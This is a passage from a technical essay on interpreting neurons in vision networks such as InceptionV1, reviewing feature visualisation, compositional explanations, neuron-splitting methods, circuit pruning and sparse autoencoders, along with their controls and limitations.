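Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a neuron's visualisation can have nothing to do with its behavior on photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that includes a classifier, *E*, trained to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. The circuit also uses a neuron *F* that detects feathers, for example, and a neuron *D* that detects doughnuts. In simplified form, it computes

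$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1-E))$$

with *k* a large constant. On photographs, the first term is zero and *A* equals *F*, so the new neuron responds to feathers. On synthetic images, the second term is zero and *A* equals *D*, so gradient ascent produces a doughnut. The researchers did this for the whole last layer and even made neurons display the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

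Nobody tampered with 4e:55, so this result shows only what is possible. To test whether something similar happens in an ordinary network, Geirhos and colleagues synthesised images for InceptionV1's output classes and compared the activations they caused in each layer with those caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 means a synthetic cat is as similar to photographs of cats as those photographs are to each other, and 0 means it is no more similar than photographs of a different class. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their similarity to photographs increased only in the last third.

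This supports Cammarata's complaint about the old images and explains why he would want to constrain new ones to follow the paths of real images. The experiment is an imperfect match for 4e:55 because it used output neurons. A synthetic image passes through more layers on the way to the output than on the way to mixed4e, so its path has more chances to diverge from those of real images. Constrained images should do better on this test almost by construction, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that passing it doesn't guarantee a visualisation is trustworthy.

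They also proved a limit on what anyone can conclude from the extremes alone. Suppose an investigator knows which images activate a neuron most and least, and both activations. Guessing the halfway value for every other image can't be wrong by more than half the range. No other method can guarantee a smaller error, even if the investigator knows the function is a trained neural network. For any method, there is some function with the same two extreme images for which the prediction is off by at least half the range somewhere.

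The theorem still applies when an investigator studies both the most and least activating images, because it already allows for access to both. A cat's face as the most activating image and a ball as the least would fit all three neurons in the table, given some inhibition from round shapes. The result is about the worst case, and real neurons are probably much better behaved than the functions in the proof. But any conclusion about a neuron from its extreme images relies on an assumption about how it responds to images in between, and only those images can test it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore and not to confirm, which seems right for 4e:55 on either reading.

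### Describing a neuron with a formula

Judging by eye what a set of images has in common is slow and subjective. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated part of the job by searching for a logical formula that matches where a neuron fires. They used photographs in which people had outlined and labelled objects, parts, colours and scenes, with 1,105 concepts in all. For each neuron, they marked the 0.5% of positions with the highest activations and compared them with the outlined regions:

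$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both the neuron's regions and the concept's}}{\text{pixels in either}}$$

If the neuron's active region covers 100 pixels, the concept covers 150, and the two share 50, the IoU (intersection over union) is 50/200, or 0.25. Earlier work had chosen the single best concept for each neuron. Mu and Andreas joined concepts with AND, OR and NOT. At each step, they kept the ten best formulas and added another concept to each, up to a length of ten.

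"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" used logical formulas of concepts to describe neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The single best label for one neuron was "bullring", but the longer formula included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts and excluded football fields. On average, the IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. That is a large relative improvement, but even the longer formulas overlap with only a small part of the neurons' activations.

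Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 neurons and their formulas by hand. They judged 40 of them (31%) to be polysemantic, firing for at least some unrelated concepts. Of the other 88, 50 had formulas made of related words, and 10 detected a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue.

The remaining 28 are the most relevant to 4e:55. Their formulas joined words with no obvious connection, but the images shared a visual property. For example, a neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detected vertical rails. The labels didn't include vertical rails, so the search could only list things that have them.

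The formula for a V detector would have the same problem. With labels for cats, cars and foxes but none for V shapes, the search would return something like "cat OR car OR fox" whichever reading of the neuron is correct. Leaving aside the 10 narrower detectors, 68 of the 128 neurons had formulas or responses that looked unrelated, and people found a shared property for 28 of these. The other 40 may include neurons whose shared property nobody noticed. For some of the 28, people may have seen a pattern that the neuron doesn't use, since the researchers judged them by looking and didn't test the rails on new images.

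La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) later improved the search in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They object that the original formulas cover only the highest activations, so they divide a neuron's activations into several ranges and find a formula for each. This could be useful for 4e:55. If cats and cars dominate the top range while flames and jets of water appear only in lower ranges, the neuron may combine a V with animal and car details, like the third neuron in the table. If all of them appear in every range, the neuron is more likely to be a plain V detector.

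Keeping only the ten best formulas at each step can also miss the best one overall. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that is guaranteed to find it. Both improvements still need labelled outlines, a limitation that *CoSy* (2024) points out, so neither can describe a neuron as a V detector unless someone has labelled the Vs.

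## Splitting a neuron by the inputs that drive it

Image galleries and logical formulas describe what a neuron responds to. The mixing account also predicts that different upstream neurons drive its responses to different subjects, such as cats and cars. Researchers can test this without first interpreting any of the neurons. They record which upstream neurons drive the neuron on each image, then check whether the images fall into groups based on those records.

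### Comparing images by their inputs

The inputs' contributions to a neuron's total on one image, each a weight times an activation, form a list:

$$c = (w_1x_1,\; w_2x_2,\; \dots,\; w_nx_n)$$

The cosine between two images' lists is 1 if the same inputs contribute in the same proportions, and 0 if the images share no contributing inputs. The table compares the lists for the three hypothetical versions of 4e:55. Each list gives the contributions of the V, the cat details and the car details, in that order. All three neurons have a total of 0.8 on both images, so only the individual contributions distinguish them.

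| Neuron's total | Cat's face | Pointed front of a car | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V* − 0.2 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| *cat* + *car* − 0.2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| 0.6*V* + 0.4*cat* + 0.4*car* − 0.2 | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.4) | 0.69 |

Intertwined detection would also give a cosine near 1, because the same mechanism would detect both cats and cars. A low cosine is therefore evidence against intertwined detection, but a high cosine is consistent with either intertwined detection or a property that cats and cars share.

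### Virtual neurons

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, turned this comparison into an algorithm. It first collects the 100 images that activate the chosen neuron most. A partial backward pass on each image then estimates how much each neuron *i* in the layer below contributed:

$$c_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the activation of neuron *i*, *y* is the activation of the chosen neuron, and the derivative is the change in *y* per unit change in *x<sub>i</sub>*. If the chosen neuron is active and only a weighted sum and a ReLU separate the layers, the derivative is the weight on *x<sub>i</sub>*, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the contribution defined above.

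The algorithm groups the 100 lists with k-means, which assigns each list to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its lists, and repeats. Each final centre defines a virtual neuron. The network doesn't change. To find which virtual neuron a new image activates, the algorithm computes the image's contributions and picks the centre closest to them.

Dreyer and colleagues tested this on the second-to-last layer of three ImageNet networks, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. One neuron split into a part for shaggy dogs and a part for mazes, and another into parts for printed letters and orcas. To score the splits, they cropped each image to the part that drove the neuron and compared the crops using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. In a good split, crops in the same group are close together in CLIP's representation and crops in different groups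 are far apart.

An alternative is to group the images by the activations of all the neurons in the same layer, as O'Mahony and colleagues did in 2023. PURE separated the crops better in all three networks, with two, three, four or five groups. It did almost as well as grouping the crops directly by their appearance with DINOv2, another large vision network. Grouping by the whole layer probably does worse than PURE because a layer's activations depend on everything in the photograph. For example, one neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon. A boat or an aeroplane in the photograph changes the layer's activations a lot but has little to do with that neuron.

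By the CLIP measure, most neurons looked fairly pure, while a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 looked more polysemantic. However, this measure can make a neuron that detects one shared property look as if it has two meanings. Dreyer and colleagues describe a neuron that seems to detect triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, and would presumably separate cats from cars whether or not 4e:55 detects a V. Examining a neuron's inputs is useful in such cases because their contributions can be similar even when CLIP's representations are far apart.

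Some of PURE's own splits may have the same problem. It split one neuron into a part for badgers and a part for hot dogs with ketchup and mustard. Both badgers and these hot dogs can show bold parallel stripes, but nobody seems to have tested whether that neuron responds to such stripes.

### Rebuilding one neuron as several

A virtual neuron exists only in the analysis, so researchers can't easily silence it or synthesise an image for it. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces a polysemantic neuron with several real ones in the network itself.

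The researchers studied the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, starting from the network's output classes. They counted a neuron as relevant to a class if it supplied more than 3% of the layer's attribution to that class's output on more than 75% of the class's training images. A neuron relevant to two classes could be polysemantic, or it could detect something the classes share, such as a feature common to two dog breeds. To tell these apart, they averaged the neuron's contributions over each class and called it polysemantic if the cosine similarity between the two averages was below 0.5. One neuron, channel 1660, was relevant to digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a cosine similarity of 0.47, just below the threshold.

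They chose 0.5 because almost all the pairs of classes below it were far apart in WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. This shows that the criterion avoids pairs of dog breeds, but the remaining pairs may still have a visual property in common, since cats and cars are also far apart in WordNet.

The next step is to divide up the inputs. If an input's average contributions on the two classes are *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, it belongs to the first class when *ρr*<sub>1</sub> > *r*<sub>2</sub> and to the second when *ρr*<sub>2</sub> > *r*<sub>1</sub>. The margin *ρ* lies between 0 and 1, and the algorithm picks the value that best separates the new neurons' activations on training images. Call the two sets of inputs *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>. Leaving out the bias, the three new neurons compute

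$$s_1 = \sum_{j\notin E_2} w_jx_j, \qquad s_2 = \sum_{j\notin E_1} w_jx_j, \qquad s_3 = \sum_{j\notin E_1\cup E_2} w_jx_j$$

and the original total is *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> − *s*<sub>3</sub>. Inputs that belong to neither class appear in both *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, and subtracting the residual neuron *s*<sub>3</sub> removes the duplicates.

The sum is correct for any choice of *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>, including a random one, so the rebuilt network always gives the same outputs as the original. Its unchanged accuracy therefore doesn't show that the split is correct.

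The activations are more informative. On new images of the first class, the first neuron averaged 114% of the original neuron's activation and the second averaged −9%. On images of the second class, they averaged −21% and 125%. The residual neuron stayed close to zero for both classes. The second neuron is the original without the first class's inputs, so this amounts to an ablation. For example, removing the inputs for clocks eliminates the response to clocks but leaves the response to cauliflowers. Values above 100% mean that the removed inputs had, on balance, reduced the response.

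Hesse and colleagues computed these averages only over neurons they had selected for having very different inputs on the two classes, so a fairly clean split was to be expected. They don't report what share of neurons met this criterion.

Splitting channel 1660 also made its visualisations clearer. The synthetic image for the original neuron mixed cauliflower texture with parts of clocks, while the images for the two new neurons each mostly showed one of the two. Faint cauliflower remained in the clock image, perhaps because both neurons kept some of the same inputs.

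### Splitting without labels

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits neurons without the class labels that Hesse and colleagues needed, and without someone choosing the number of groups, as PURE requires. It groups the contributions with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and leaves out scattered points. If HDBSCAN finds only one group, the neuron stays whole. Otherwise, the method splits the neuron into pieces that always add up to the original. Each weight goes to the pieces whose groups depend on it most, or is shared equally among all the pieces if no group stands out.

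The researchers mainly tested DINOv2, a vision transformer, and repeated some of the tests on other networks, including the convolutional ConvNeXt V2. The coherence score in the table measures how similarly the network represents the 100 images that most activate a piece. The prediction score measures how well the presence of a single named concept predicts a piece's activation on images that weren't used to choose the concept. Both scores are percentages.

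| Network | What was scored | Coherence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| DINOv2 | random pieces | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| DINOv2 | DUNE pieces | 64.9 | 34.1 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | original neurons | 9.9 | 18.2 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | DUNE pieces | 32.7 | 18.5 |

The random pieces come from dividing each neuron's weights into arbitrary groups. They barely improve on the original neurons, so DUNE's gains in DINOv2 must come from structure in the contributions, not just from having more pieces.

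The results for ConvNeXt V2 are more relevant to networks like InceptionV1, but they are weaker than those for DINOv2. The images that activated each piece most strongly were more alike than those for the original neuron, but a single concept predicted the activations of the pieces no better than those of the original neurons. The method may therefore have sorted the strongest images without finding simpler features. DINOv2 is an easier case because the neurons tested there are outputs of a linear projection, which a transformer adds to its residual stream without a ReLU. Features are less likely to line up with single neurons in that position, so it isn't surprising that the method could split these neurons.

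The number of pieces depends heavily on the settings, so it isn't a count of the features in a neuron. DINOv2's neurons split into about eight pieces each when the researchers grouped the 400,000 strongest activations, and about four when they used 60,000. Lowering the minimum group size from 1,000 activations to 750 raised the average number of pieces from eight to eleven. Even with 60,000 activations, 673 of the layer's 768 neurons split.

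### Pruning back to the pixels

These methods use contributions from only one layer back, which is a problem if that layer has already mixed the features. If a bottleneck channel responded to both cats and cars and drove the neuron on both, the contributions would look the same for both kinds of image, even if the network had separate cat and car detectors one layer earlier. In ResNet-50, the 2,048 neurons that Hesse and colleagues studied take their input from only 512 channels, so this could easily happen.

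*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* follows the neuron's inputs all the way back to the image. It scores every kernel, the small grid of weights between one channel and another, by

$$S = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}\right|$$

where *a* is the kernel's own output at each of the *H* × *W* positions and *f* is the activation to preserve. Adding up the scores over a set of images, keeping the kernels with the highest totals and deleting the rest leaves a circuit for those images. There is no retraining, so whatever the circuit computes was already in the network.

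The researchers applied this to a neuron in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer that responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They pruned one circuit to preserve the response to terriers and another to preserve the response to cylinders, keeping between 50% and 0.5% of the kernels upstream of the neuron. As they removed more kernels, each circuit lost its response to the other subject well before it lost the response it was pruned to preserve. The two circuits used mostly the same kernels in the first layer and diverged after that. A second neuron, which responds to monkeys' faces and written text, gave a similar result.

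They then randomly divided the terrier and cylinder images into two halves, each containing both subjects, and pruned a circuit for each half. These circuits overlapped heavily and preserved both halves equally well, so the method doesn't separate just any two sets of images.

This is better evidence of separate pathways than a one-layer comparison, but it covers only two neurons. The researchers had looked for neurons whose most strongly activating images formed distinct clusters in the layer's activations, so these two were already likely to show separate pathways. They had also fine-tuned this copy of AlexNet to use fewer kernels, which lowered its accuracy from 56.6% to 53.0%. The fine-tuning might have made its pathways more separate.

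### When a split is misleading

K-means returns as many groups as it is asked for, even when there are none. For example, a pure neuron's contributions might be spread evenly along a single line from 0 to 1 if brighter images relied a little more on one input. With *k* = 2, the algorithm cuts the line in the middle. The average distance between points is then 1/6 within a group and 1/2 between groups, which looks like a clear separation. HDBSCAN handles this case better, but it can still find real clusters that don't matter, such as indoor and outdoor photographs.

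One remedy is to measure how well the images would cluster by chance. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) tried this on ResNet-50, grouping the 50 image patches that activated each neuron most by their CLIP representations. For a chance baseline, it rotated the representations at random and clustered them again. But rotation preserves every distance between the points, so any clusters remain and the comparison can't show whether they arose by chance. A better baseline would be points drawn from one smooth cloud with the same overall spread.

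Their results show how fragile such groupings can be. A neuron that consistently responded to dogs' faces still had minor subgroups by pose and viewpoint. The ranking of neurons based on 40 patches per neuron had a correlation of only 0.42 with the ranking based on 50. Gupta and Kumar also warn that the strongest activations are a biased sample, which may miss a second meaning that activates the neuron only moderately.

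This bias could easily affect 4e:55. If it resembles the third neuron in the first table, a cat's face and a car front each give it a total of 0.8, while a flame gives it 0.4. The 100 strongest images would then all be cats and cars, and k-means would split them neatly by their different details. The V would contribute more than those details on each image, but this would go unnoticed because the sample would contain no flames. A common class can also dominate the sample. In two ResNet-50 neurons, Dreyer and colleagues found that near-identical contributions from photographs of one class, lacewings for one neuron and buckeyes for the other, distorted the grouping.

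The hardest problem, which even a perfect sample wouldn't solve, is that related cases can have separate inputs, as they do for the dog-head neuron. If 4e:55 added up one detector for pointed animal faces and another for pointed car fronts, the cosine between cats and cars would be 0, just as it would if the neuron mixed unrelated features. This is realistic, because AlexNet's neuron for concentric circles has circuits for two arcs that share less than 10% of their kernels. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* argues that a neuron detecting a shared feature should not split into separate circuits for cats and cars, but the paper's own circle detector shows that this doesn't hold as a general rule.

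A clean split is therefore good evidence against intertwined detection and against a single shared input, but not against a shared property.

### Controls

The most useful control would be to run the same procedure on neurons that researchers already understand, such as curve detectors. Researchers could sort a detector's strongest images by a visible but irrelevant property, for example whether the curve is lighter or darker than its background, and prune a circuit for each group. If those circuits separated as cleanly as the circuits for terriers and cylinders, a clean split would be weak evidence that the groups differ in meaning. The dog-head neuron would be a harder test because left-facing and right-facing heads have separate pathways. It should split, showing how circuits separate when the cases are related.

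Random splits are a weaker check but an easy one. Bağcı and colleagues divided the weights at random, which tests whether smaller pieces look purer simply because there are more of them. Dividing the images at random, as in the AlexNet experiment, tests whether the method can separate groups that don't differ. Neither split tests whether the method separates groups that differ in irrelevant ways, so the pure neurons are needed too.

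The third control is to ablate one group's inputs. Silencing some of a neuron's direct inputs lowers its total input by exactly what they contributed, so the result on the images used to form the groups is known in advance. Hesse and colleagues used new images of the same subjects, which tests whether the split generalises but not what the groups have in common.

The test images for this should belong to neither group. With 4e:55, researchers could silence the inputs from mixed4d that mainly drive it on cats, then measure its response to flames and to round-faced Persian cats. If those inputs detect cats' whiskers and eyes, silencing them should remove most of the neuron's response to the Persians without changing its response to the flames. If they detect a V shape instead, the response to the flames should weaken, and the Persians should have had little effect even before the inputs were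 silenced. The neuron might also respond to flames as strongly as before when both the cat inputs and the car inputs are silenced. That would mean it has a third source of input, which a search among its strongest images had missed.

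## Looking for pure features across many neurons

Splitting a neuron by its inputs can't reveal a feature that the layer spreads over many neurons, because each neuron responds to it only weakly. Suppose each of five neurons has a main feature that raises its activation by 1, and a sixth feature raises all five activations by 0.4. The images that activate each neuron most will show its main feature, so PURE and similar methods would miss the sixth. But the average activation of the five neurons is 0.4 when only the sixth feature is present and 0.2 when only one main feature is present, so a threshold between those values detects the sixth feature.

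Researchers therefore search for directions in the whole layer. A layer has infinitely many directions, so every search needs a rule for choosing among them, and that rule affects what the search finds.

### Averaging similar images

One rule is to choose directions that point towards groups of images the layer represents similarly. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) applied this rule to InceptionV3, a successor to InceptionV1. They mainly studied a layer of 2,048 neurons near the end of the network. For each image *x*, they averaged each neuron's activations over all positions, giving a list *φ*(*x*) of 2,048 numbers.

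They then took the 100 images that most activated a chosen neuron and merged the most similar lists into groups, stopping when the groups were more than a set distance apart. This fixed the number of groups, and k-means then assigned the images to them. After dropping outliers and groups of fewer than five images, the researchers averaged the lists in each group *C* and scaled the result to length 1:

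$$v_C = \frac{m_C}{\lVert m_C\rVert}, \qquad m_C = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\phi(x)$$

Neuron 35 responded to apples and to sports, and the method produced a concept vector, *v<sub>C</sub>*, for each. Feature visualisation of the neuron itself gave nothing recognisable. Visualising the apple vector gave round shapes with a hollow for the stem, and visualising the sports vector gave large green areas like football pitches.

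Eight people, three of them experts, looked at images for the concept vectors of the layer's first eight neurons. When one image came from a different concept, they always spotted it, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time.

This shows that the groups look coherent to people, but not that the network treats them as separate features. The layer's activations as a whole differ between apples and sports, so averaging them would give two clean vectors even if neuron 35 detected something they share, such as the green of some apples and football pitches. The number of concepts also depends on the distance setting. At one setting, neuron 1 had separate vectors for scuba divers and for other underwater scenes, and at a higher one, a single vector for both. Because the search starts from one neuron's strongest images, it would still miss the sixth feature in the example above.

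### Grouping by which neurons are on

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that ReLU can make the meaning of a concept vector depend on its strength, although the vector is supposed to mean the same thing at any strength. When they scaled up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar without changing their direction, the network changed its answer to cheetah. Scaling can push later neurons above or below their thresholds, which changes what the later layers compute.

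As long as the same neurons stay on, a ReLU network computes a weighted sum plus a constant. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a region with flat sides, called a polytope. For example, a network that computes ReLU(*x* − *y*) + ReLU(*y* − *x*) outputs *x* − *y* in the region where *x* is larger and *y* − *x* in the region where *y* is larger. Researchers can compare two patterns by writing each as a string of ones and zeros and counting the places where the strings differ. Regions with similar strings usually apply similar functions, so Black and colleagues predicted that a polysemantic neuron would be active in several regions, each with a single meaning.

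Their example of a polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 is neuron 233 of mixed5a, which responds to dogs' noses, metal poles and possibly boats. They used a PyTorch version that differs from the original network, so the neuron may have no exact counterpart in the original. They clustered activations from one branch of mixed4c with HDBSCAN and found that most clusters had a single clear subject, such as a particular kind of animal.

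This is weaker support for the prediction than it sounds, because the InceptionV1 groups were based on ordinary activations, and the groups displayed for on/off patterns came from GPT-2, a language model. Neither set of groups showed the nose-and-pole neuron splitting into pure regions. As with CLIP, separate groups for cats and cars would not show that 4e:55 mixes the two.

Black and colleagues also measured where the boundaries between regions lie. For pairs of images, they counted the neurons that were on for one image and off for the other, then divided that count by the distance between the two sets of activations. In the trained network, pairs from different classes had slightly more boundaries per unit of distance than pairs from the same class, and the difference grew in later layers. An untrained network did not show this pattern. Training therefore seems to place boundaries between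 classes, but this measurement doesn't show whether any one neuron mixes features.

A more basic limitation of grouping is that each activation belongs to only one group. An image of a cat next to a car would need its own group, and so would every other pair of subjects. Describing the image as a cat plus a car would require far fewer categories.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder describes activations as sums of this kind. In a convolutional layer, the activations of all the neurons at one position form a list *x*. An encoder turns the list into feature strengths *z*, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the original list:

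$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

There are usually several times as many features as neurons. Column *d<sub>i</sub>* of *W<sub>d</sub>* is the direction of feature *i*, and *z<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly that feature is present. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

averaged over many activations. The first term, the reconstruction loss, penalises differences between the original list and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, which favours descriptions with a small total feature strength. The network being studied doesn't change.

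The earlier example with neurons A and B, where a car raised both, shows how the penalty separates features. A car gives the list (1, 1). Describing it with one feature along A and another along B takes a strength of 1 for each, a total of 2. A single feature along the diagonal, with a direction of length 1, needs a strength of 1.41. If cars are common enough, training will give them their own feature. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this as competition, because each feature has to improve the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty on its strength.

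The directions need a fixed length, or training could shrink the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. With *λ* = 0.2, the best strength for a lone feature whose true value is 1 is 0.9. Many newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest strengths.

### Curves and boundaries in InceptionV1

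Liv Gorton applied this method to the first five layers of InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. She sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with large activations because most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, produce small ones. In mixed3b, she used only the 96 neurons of the 5×5 branch, which contains the curve detectors, and trained an autoencoder with eight times as many features.

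Some of these features matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at orientations where there had been gaps between the detectors. Gorton tested them with drawn curves of many orientations and radii, as researchers had done for the original neurons. She also found features that split up several neurons:

| Neuron | What it responds to | Features found |
|---|---|---|
| 44 in the second convolutional layer | no clear category | brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast, complex Gabor filters |
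| 3b:376 | boundaries, preferably with fur on one side | a general boundary detector and one specific to fur, at the same orientation |
| 3b:359 | curves in two very different orientations | a detector for each curve and one for both |

The remaining double-curve feature was awkward, since a method for separating the two curves should not produce one. Gorton suspected that it was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. This fits her suspicion, but it also shows that the result depends on the penalty. Choosing the penalty that gives the cleanest separation assumes that the curves are separate features.

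Other checks were more independent. Gorton looked at photographs from ten ranges of activation strength instead of only the strongest activations, which reduces the risk of missing a second meaning. She also trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b and found that many features were spread over several branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. An autoencoder trained on a single branch can therefore leave some features mixed.

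The new curve features may have a simpler explanation. Curve detectors tolerate some variation in orientation, so two neighbouring detectors may both respond weakly to a curve between their preferred orientations. A combination of the two could respond best to that curve even if the network has no separate feature for it. Gorton reports no ablations or tests of the weights that would rule this out. She calls the study a very early report and presents its results as examples, not a systematic survey.

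*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) extended the approach to mixed4a through mixed4e, the layers that contain the disputed neurons. It mainly examines which branches the features concentrate in and leaves a fuller account of the network to future work.

### Newer vision models

Most recent work applies sparse autoencoders to vision transformers. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understood the features extracted from six such models. Participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, with maps of where it was active. They then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. A score of 50 means choosing a place with average activation, and 100 means choosing the peak.

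The median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and 71 for DINOv2, which learned without labels. Participants could therefore predict a lot about where these features respond. When they described features in words, they were most confident about those from DINOv2, even though it had the lowest location score and the least agreement between descriptions. People's confidence about what a feature means is evidently a poor guide to whether they understand it. All the features came from autoencoders, so the study can't show whether such features are easier to understand than neurons.

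Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used a language model as the interpreter instead. Given captions for small patches of five images and the feature's activation on each patch, it generated a hypothesis about what the feature detected. A language model then used this hypothesis to predict activations on other images. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Standard measures, such as how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds activations, did not correlate with this score or with each other.

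*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) points out that strongly activating images are also an unreliable guide when a feature responds to a whole scene instead of one spot. Researchers can instead change the feature and observe the effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) edited features in several vision tasks and reported that the models' behavior changed predictably. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes switching on one feature while a vision model processes a blank white image. A language model connected to the vision model then describes the image, and since the image is blank, the description should reflect the feature.

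### Features that the method may have created

The sparsity penalty favours any direction that lowers the total feature strength needed to describe common inputs, whether or not the network uses that direction as a unit. Suppose a layer has three pure neurons, for V shapes, fur and metal. A cat activates the first two and a car activates the first and third, with strength 1 each. Describing either image with these neurons takes a total strength of 2, while a dedicated cat or car feature takes 1.41. A small autoencoder might therefore learn a cat feature and a car feature, both with a large weight on the V neuron. A reader would conclude that this neuron mixes cats and cars, although it detects only V shapes.

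This is why Cammarata objects to studying decompositions. He thinks they replace the network with a second model of how it would look untangled, and that researchers then usually ignore the original. If the original was never tangled, the second model is at best unnecessary.

Leiphone reports that he found the responses of features from sparse autoencoders to be several times broader than those of the original neurons, whereas purer features should have narrower responses. The article concludes that the extracted features may well be mathematical illusions, but that is the reporter's wording, and the result doesn't establish it. Leiphone doesn't explain how he measured breadth. If he counted weak activations, a feature might seem broad because the one-layer encoder responds faintly to many irrelevant images. In Gorton's examples, by contrast, the features of 3b:359 were mostly narrower than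 the neuron, though she chose neurons that already looked polysemantic.

Studies of language models provide more direct evidence of a problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. A second language model wrote explanations of the features, then used those explanations to judge where each feature was active. In many settings, the explanations worked about as well for random models as for trained ones. The scores fell close to chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared.

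An autoencoder can find readable features even in a random network, which has learned nothing, so readable features alone do not show that training created them. One explanation is that the text already consists of many distinct, rare items, which the random weights mix together and the autoencoder separates again. Photographs also contain recurring elements, such as edges and patches of colour, so the same thing could happen in a vision network. Running Gorton's procedure on a copy of InceptionV1 with random weights would show how many of InceptionV1's features depend on training.

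Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the method on artificial activations built from known features. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 possible features in 100 dimensions, and some features appeared much more often than others. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the largest feature strengths, recovered 43%.

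They also trained autoencoders on real language models with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. The mildest version still had considerable room to learn, because each direction only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which allows a component of up to 0.6 at right angles to it. Even so, these results show that a high interpretability score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

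### Replies to the objection

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg, Garg and colleagues, 2026) argues that autoencoders recover real features in order of how common they are, with larger autoencoders adding rarer ones. If the features were arbitrary, different autoencoders should produce different ones. Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two large embedding models, which convert inputs into lists of numbers, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. As the theory predicts, many features of the small autoencoders reappeared in all the larger ones, and autoencoders trained on different data shared the features that were common in both datasets.

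The theory also predicts that a large enough autoencoder will find both a general feature and its special cases. In the example with V shapes, it would find the V as well as the cat and the car, which would make the misreading less likely. This is a good reply to the charge that the features are arbitrary, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because features that only reflect patterns in the data should also reappear whenever the data contain those patterns. It would help to know whether features extracted from a random network are equally stable.

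Heap and colleagues also found that features in the random language models mostly responded to one or a few specific words at every depth, while features in the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers. Autoencoders therefore do pick up something that training adds, even though the usual scores don't measure it. The equivalent evidence in InceptionV1 would be features in mixed4e that respond to a kind of object across many poses and textures and have no counterpart in a random copy of the network.

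### Testing whether the network uses a feature

The simplest causal test is to remove a feature from the layer's activations and run the rest of the network:

$$x' = x - z_i d_i$$

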